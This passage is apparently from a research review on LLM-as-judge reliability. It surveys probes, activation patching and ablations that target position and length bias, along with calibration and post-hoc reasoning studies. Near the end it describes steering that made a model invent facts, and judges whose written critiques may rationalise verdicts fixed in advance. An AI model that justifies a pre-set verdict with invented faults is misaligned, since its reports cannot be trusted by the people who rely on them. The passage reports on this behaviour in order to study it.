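A further experiment counts against that reading. Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the last token's activations at every layer and had the models judge MT-Bench again. The models' scores changed by between −0.01 and +0.03, so they judged about as well without it. The same information may lie along several directions, in which case removing one would do little. The prompt had also already stated a choice when the researchers recorded the activations, so the probe may have picked up the model's reaction to that choice, which need not resemble how the model reaches a verdict.

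### Fifty judges on misleading pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still has the information needed for the right one. Their main test is the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The table shows average agreement with human labels for 50 open judges.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
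| Verdict in one order | 48.3% |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the residual stream | 84.6% |
| The same probe after controls for surface features | 68.6% |
| The same controls, with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Order averaging made the verdicts slightly worse because position bias had been partly masking a preference for longer answers. The judges' median accuracy on LLMBar's easy pairs was 89%, so they weren't generally incompetent.

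Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%, so a probe trained on these labels could achieve most of the gain from 45.6% to 84.6% by learning that rule alone. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. It then scored 68.6%, about 18 points above the result with shuffled labels. On a subset with balanced lengths, a probe scored 68.4%, compared with 48.2% for the order-averaged verdicts.

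The activations therefore contain something beyond length that predicts the human labels. But the researchers controlled only for the features they measured, and if the regression was linear, as is usual, a nonlinear effect of length could remain.

The gain is also much smaller on most other benchmarks. In the next table, "length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths. The probe is the residual-stream probe without surface controls, and all figures are percentages.

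| Benchmark | Length alone | Order-averaged verdict | Probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 | 22.3 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 | 39.0 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 6.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 | 3.9 |
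| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 | −2.7 |

Without the first two rows, the average gain is about 2.6 points. Mukherjee and Sitaram report a larger overall gain, 11.7 points for a simpler probe, because they compare the probe with verdicts from a single order. They found that the gain rises with how accurately length alone predicts the labels (rank correlation 0.90), and they suggest reading the activations only when that accuracy is at least about 75%.

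They also predicted that probes would not help when judges score one answer at a time, since there is no second answer to differ in length or position. As predicted, the probes did not help on two sets of answers in Indian languages. But both the judges' own scores (−0.006 and 0.013) and the probes' scores (0.017 and −0.053) had almost no correlation with the human ratings of those answers. The judges may have had no useful information about the answers, so the result only weakly supports the explanation based on surface features.

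### Direct verdicts from judges that may not be ready

Mukherjee and Sitaram read each verdict from the token probabilities at the point where the verdict is due, and they describe no written critique. Their main results are therefore about direct verdicts and don't show that a judge would still have gone wrong if it had reasoned first. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning made Qwen3.5-4B much more accurate on LLMBar, so writing can also bring out information that a direct verdict misses.

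Some of the 50 judges, such as QwQ-32B, normally reason before they answer, so an immediate verdict may represent them badly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured this problem in smaller models. Three Qwen3 judges began their reply with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Verdicts read from the first token of those replies mostly favored whichever answer came first. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the answers reversed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, but only 47.5% of the verdicts the judges gave after writing their reply.

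The forced reading changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so it probably doesn't explain the 45.6% on LLMBar. It could distort measurements of position bias much more. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that Mistral-Small-24B gave its verdict in the expected format only 0.3% of the time before they fine-tuned it, so this concern applies to their work.

### Switching off position and length

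Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on the activations of 41 of the judges. For patching, they ran the same pair of answers in both orders and copied the residual stream at the verdict position from one run into the other. A judge that prefers the same answer in both orders writes "A" in one run and "B" in the other, so a patch that carries the decision should change the letter. The next token depends on little besides the last layer at that position, so copying that layer would change the letter almost by definition. The informative measurement is therefore the earliest layer at which a patch changes it.

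The median judge changed its verdict when the patch was applied 58% of the way through the layers. The researchers also read the verdict directly by applying the model's final output step to each earlier layer. This gave the eventual verdict only from 91% of the way through, and in 34 of 39 judges the patch worked at an earlier layer than the direct reading. A state can therefore determine the verdict before the output step can read the verdict from it. The 58% is approximate because the researchers tested ten depths with only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

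They traced part of the position bias to a small number of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off the most influential heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. This is good evidence that these heads contribute to the position bias, because switching off random heads had a much smaller effect.

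They found a direction for length in each judge's activations and removed it. This changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 on their scale, where 0 means no bias, which is a slight overcorrection. However, the judges' agreement with human labels did not improve.

### Whose preference the probe finds

If a judge already preferred the right answer but a length bias outweighed that preference, removing the bias should have improved its verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that the useful signal has to be read from the activations. But the judge may never have formed that preference, and the probe may instead have learned it from human labels.

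Suppose people prefer the kettle description that stays within a 50-word limit. A model that reads the request and both answers may represent the limit and the rough length of each answer, as it might for any text. A probe trained on human labels can learn to combine these representations to pick the answer people prefer, even if the judge never compared either length with the limit. In that case, the probe makes the comparison, so we learn what people want from its success but little about what the judge prefers.

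The probes' poor transfer fits this account. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2, and when probes were trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, they beat the verdicts in only one of eight cases. If the probes were reading a general preference inside the judge, they should transfer better. Some evidence against this account is that a probe trained on 49 judges raised a held-out judge's accuracy on LLMBar by 8 points without using any of that judge's labels. But judges that read the same text may well represent it in similar ways, and this probe also learned from human labels for LLMBar.

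Mukherjee and Sitaram say their results show that human preferences can be decoded and that internal states can change the verdict, but do not show that the judge used the decoded preference. They also found almost no relation between how early a patch changed a judge's verdict and how much that judge gained from a probe (rank correlation 0.06).

To separate the two accounts, a researcher could run a control that shows the model the same pairs with a different instruction, such as to translate both answers, and train another probe on those activations. If that probe matched the human labels as well as the original did, the information would come from reading the answers and not from judging them. Comparing a probe trained on human labels with one trained on the judge's own verdicts would also help, using pairs where the judge and the human labelers disagree.

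A developer who only wants better labels can use a probe without settling this question. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on LLMBar preferences. It chose the right answer in 46.3% of test pairs when trained on a judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on a probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and on RewardBench 2 the probe's labels gained at most about 3 points.

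### Predicting flips and mistakes

The objection about human labels doesn't apply when the probe predicts the judge's own behaviour. *Will the Judge Flip?* trains probes to predict from a single judgment whether swapping the order of the answers would reverse it. The four judges wrote brief reasoning, then a confidence score and a verdict, and the researchers recorded the activations just before the verdict token. They ran the swapped order only to see which verdicts flipped.

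The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing pairs that flip from pairs that don't, where guessing gives 0.5. The baseline combines the judge's stated confidence, the logits of the two verdicts, the answers' lengths and the verdict itself. It includes the verdict because, if a judge favours the first position, its choice of the first answer already suggests that the pair may flip.

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Baseline, JudgeBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Probe, MT-Bench |
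|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probes tested on MT-Bench were trained only on JudgeBench, so whatever they detect isn't specific to one set of questions. Random variation is unlikely to explain the flips. When the researchers repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

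Developers could use these probes to decide which pairs to judge twice, although the researchers didn't test how much work this would save. The activations come from the end of the reasoning, so they can't show whether a flip began in the critique or at the verdict. A probe could also succeed just by detecting close pairs, which flip more easily.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the chance that a judge's verdict is correct. The judge reasons first, and the probe then reads its activations at the last token. They trained the probes on the two PPE datasets, but not on JudgeBench or RewardBench. The next table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy for two judges (lower is better).

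| Test set | Llama 70B, stated confidence | Llama 70B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated confidence | Qwen 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct answers | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.028 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probes do worse on RewardBench because the judges are more accurate there. The judges' confidence, which is usually too high, is about right on these easy pairs, while the probes' confidence stays low. On human preferences, Qwen 32B's majority verdict over ten samples was slightly better calibrated than the probe (0.065), but it took about ten times as much compute.

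A probe can be well calibrated and still fail to pick out the wrong verdicts. If a judge is right 60% of the time, a probe that outputs 0.60 for every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues' probes separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. They therefore seem better suited to correcting overconfidence than to catching individual mistakes.

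### Decoding the verdict before the critique

A probe that reads the activations before the judge starts writing could test whether the critique justifies a choice the judge has already made. The verdict token is of little use for this because Xu found that it only repeats the conclusion when the judge reasons first. The closest experiment so far is on question answering rather than judging. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models questions with two possible answers. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning and trained probes to predict each model's final answer.

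The table averages their results over the five models. AUC is the same measure as AUROC.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Probe's AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are often fixed before they reason, except in logical deduction, where the models compute the answer as they write. The results on sport fit this less well, because reasoning improved accuracy almost as much as in logical deduction, yet the probe could usually predict the answer before the reasoning began.

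Predicting a model's answer with a probe isn't enough to show that the reasoning had no effect on it. On the sport questions, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted the eventual answer with an AUC of 0.956. But when the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in 52% of them. This suggests that the answer still depended on the reasoning, though the dots themselves may have disturbed the model. By contrast, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

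*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the answer a model would give if it had to stop now from a forecast of its final answer. In the train example, a judge might be unsure when giving a direct verdict but choose A after almost every critique. A probe could be used to predict, before the critique, that this judge will choose A. The forecast would be accurate because it includes the expected effect of the critique.

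Rerunning the judge from partway through its critique cannot replace a probe if the rerun uses greedy decoding. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that the model then reproduces the text it wrote before, so getting the same verdict does not show when the model decided.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' directions, which changed answers more often than steering in unrelated directions. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi wrote under steering that he was a basketball player and reached the opposite answer. Other steered responses stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. An early preference in a judge could similarly lead it to invent a fault in one answer, or to write a fair critique and then give a verdict that contradicts it.

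But the steering continued through the final answer, so it may have pushed the answer token directly instead of changing an early decision. It also had little effect on the one reasoning model tested, although probes had some success there. And later reasoning can still change an answer formed early. In the anachronism task, where early prediction was almost perfect, inserting mistaken reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model.

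For a pairwise judge, the early probe would first have to beat simpler predictors, such as the answers' lengths and the judge's direct verdict. A patch could then test whether the early state affects what the judge writes. In the bread example, the researcher would record the activations just before the critique with the 1950 label on answer A, copy them into a run without the label, and let the judge write freely from there. If the judge now faulted only answer A for leaving out gluten and chose B, the early state would have shaped both the critique and the verdict. If nothing changed, the preference might still be decodable at that point, but there would be no evidence from the patch that it had influenced the judge's writing.
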